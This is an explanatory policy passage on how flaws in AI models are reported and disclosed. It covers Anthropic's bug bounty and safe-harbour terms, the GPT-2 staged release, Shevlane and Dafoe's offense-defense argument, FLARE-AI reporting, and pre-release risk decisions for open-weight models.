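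Anthropic handles reports of software flaws and model flaws separately. In May 2026 it limited its bug bounty to its infrastructure and code, excluding jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which people can report to a separate email address. An earlier program, described in Anthropic's *Expanding Our Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2024), offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works consistently across many dangerous subjects. The researchers tested safeguards that Anthropic had not yet deployed, so it could still change them in response to a report before anybody depended on them.

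Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish flaws in its systems, but asks them to tell nobody until it gives written permission. It sets no deadline for giving permission, though it will soon hold other vendors to a 30-day deadline for serious flaws. A researcher who reports a flaw to Anthropic is therefore in much the same position as one who reported to Microsoft in 2010, although a company that runs its own servers can usually deploy a fix faster than most of the vendors Anthropic will report flaws to.

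### Legal protection for testers

Of the policies that mention AI, 67% include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, compared with 18% of the others. If a policy excludes jailbreaks, its safe harbour may not cover people who look for them. Anthropic's safe harbour covers good-faith research that follows its disclosure policy, and Anthropic alone judges what counts as good faith. But the policy excludes adversarial testing of Anthropic's models, so people who test for jailbreaks can't be sure they are protected, although Anthropic invites them to report what they find.

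No company can promise researchers immunity from criminal law. If an image generator produces sexual images of children, keeping them as evidence or sending them to the developer may be a crime. Longpre and colleagues compared twelve reporting systems and found that only one gave any guidance on this. A researcher who tests an open-weight model on her own computer avoids most of the legal risks of testing somebody else's server, but she still faces this one.

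### Should software's rules carry over?

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2, a text-generating model, because it feared people would use them to write fake news and reviews. It called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Critics also borrowed from software security, arguing that attackers could build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile.

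In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) suggested that the debate over releasing AI models had borrowed conclusions from software security that might not fit. Publishing software flaws often helps defenders because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and updates distribute it easily. Misuse of AI tends to exploit people's habits instead. For example, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting people's trust in a familiar voice, which a software update cannot fix.

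Shevlane and Dafoe also doubted that defenders could rely on detecting AI-generated material. The team behind Grover, a fake news generator, found that the articles that got past its detector were harder to detect afterwards. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. Like Swire, they looked at what attackers and defenders each gain from the information, and they added that it matters most to attackers who are skilled enough to use it but not to discover it themselves.

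They were writing about publishing research and models, not about reporting a flaw in a model that already exists, so their conclusion doesn't transfer directly. A hosted model does fairly well by their criteria, because one company can apply a fix centrally. An open-weight model does badly on misuse but better on flaws that endanger its users. They also left out the benefits that openness brings to science and the economy, which they said might outweigh the harm to security.

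Others want to adapt the rules. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed a version of coordinated disclosure for machine learning, where the existing system had few precedents. For example, CERT published a note on a flaw in Cylance's malware detector, but the flaw never got an entry in the CVE catalogue. Longpre and several co-authors argued for disclosure by outsiders in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). FLARE-AI, which builds on that paper, has a form with six required fields and lets the reporter send the completed report to several developers, coordinators and databases at once.

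Reporting through FLARE-AI helps when many companies share a flaw, but it doesn't make the flaw easier to fix. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether these reports lead to faster action. They also acknowledge that collecting reports in one place could attract attackers, though the system doesn't store them by default.

The adapted rules may be most useful for deciding what counts as a flaw. At DEF CON in 2024, organisers gave participants documents that stated what a model was for, and asked for statistical evidence that it did something else. An independent panel ruled on disputes. Developers therefore couldn't dismiss a report just by saying that models are unpredictable, and one strange answer wasn't enough to prove a flaw.

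### Deciding before release

If a released model can't be recalled, the most important decision is whether to release it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that this irreversibility makes every step before release more important. Tse and colleagues would set lower warning levels for dangerous capabilities in open-weight models than in hosted ones, because a host can still catch some misuse after release. The Singapore Consensus calls for developers to test the worst case, including malicious retraining. The 2025 safety report cites evidence that leaving harmful subjects out of the training data prevents misuse more robustly.

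OpenAI did some testing of this kind before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. The larger model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge that could help someone cause harm. Open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI scored about the same.

A developer could conclude from such a comparison that releasing its model adds little danger, because equivalent models are already available. This added danger, called the marginal risk, is sensible to measure. But if every developer compares its model only with the last one released, each increase can look small while the total keeps growing. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude the argument that somebody else will publish anyway, and ask instead what decision the whole field should make. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* proposes that release reviews estimate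 which attackers and defenders a delayed release would slow down. It acknowledges that current evidence can't supply those estimates, since the gap between two models' release dates doesn't show how long an attacker would take to find a substitute.

The theory of disclosure also implies a drawback to moving the decision earlier, because doing so limits independent scrutiny. Outsiders can inspect an open-weight model far more thoroughly than a hosted one, and Tse and colleagues count this scrutiny among the main benefits of release. A developer that tests in private asks people to trust its assurances, as lock-makers did before Hobbs.

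One compromise is to offer the model as a hosted service first and release the weights later. Outsiders would see less than with the weights, but they could find many of the flaws while the developer could still retrain the model. A finder could also set a meaningful deadline, because the developer could still postpone the release.
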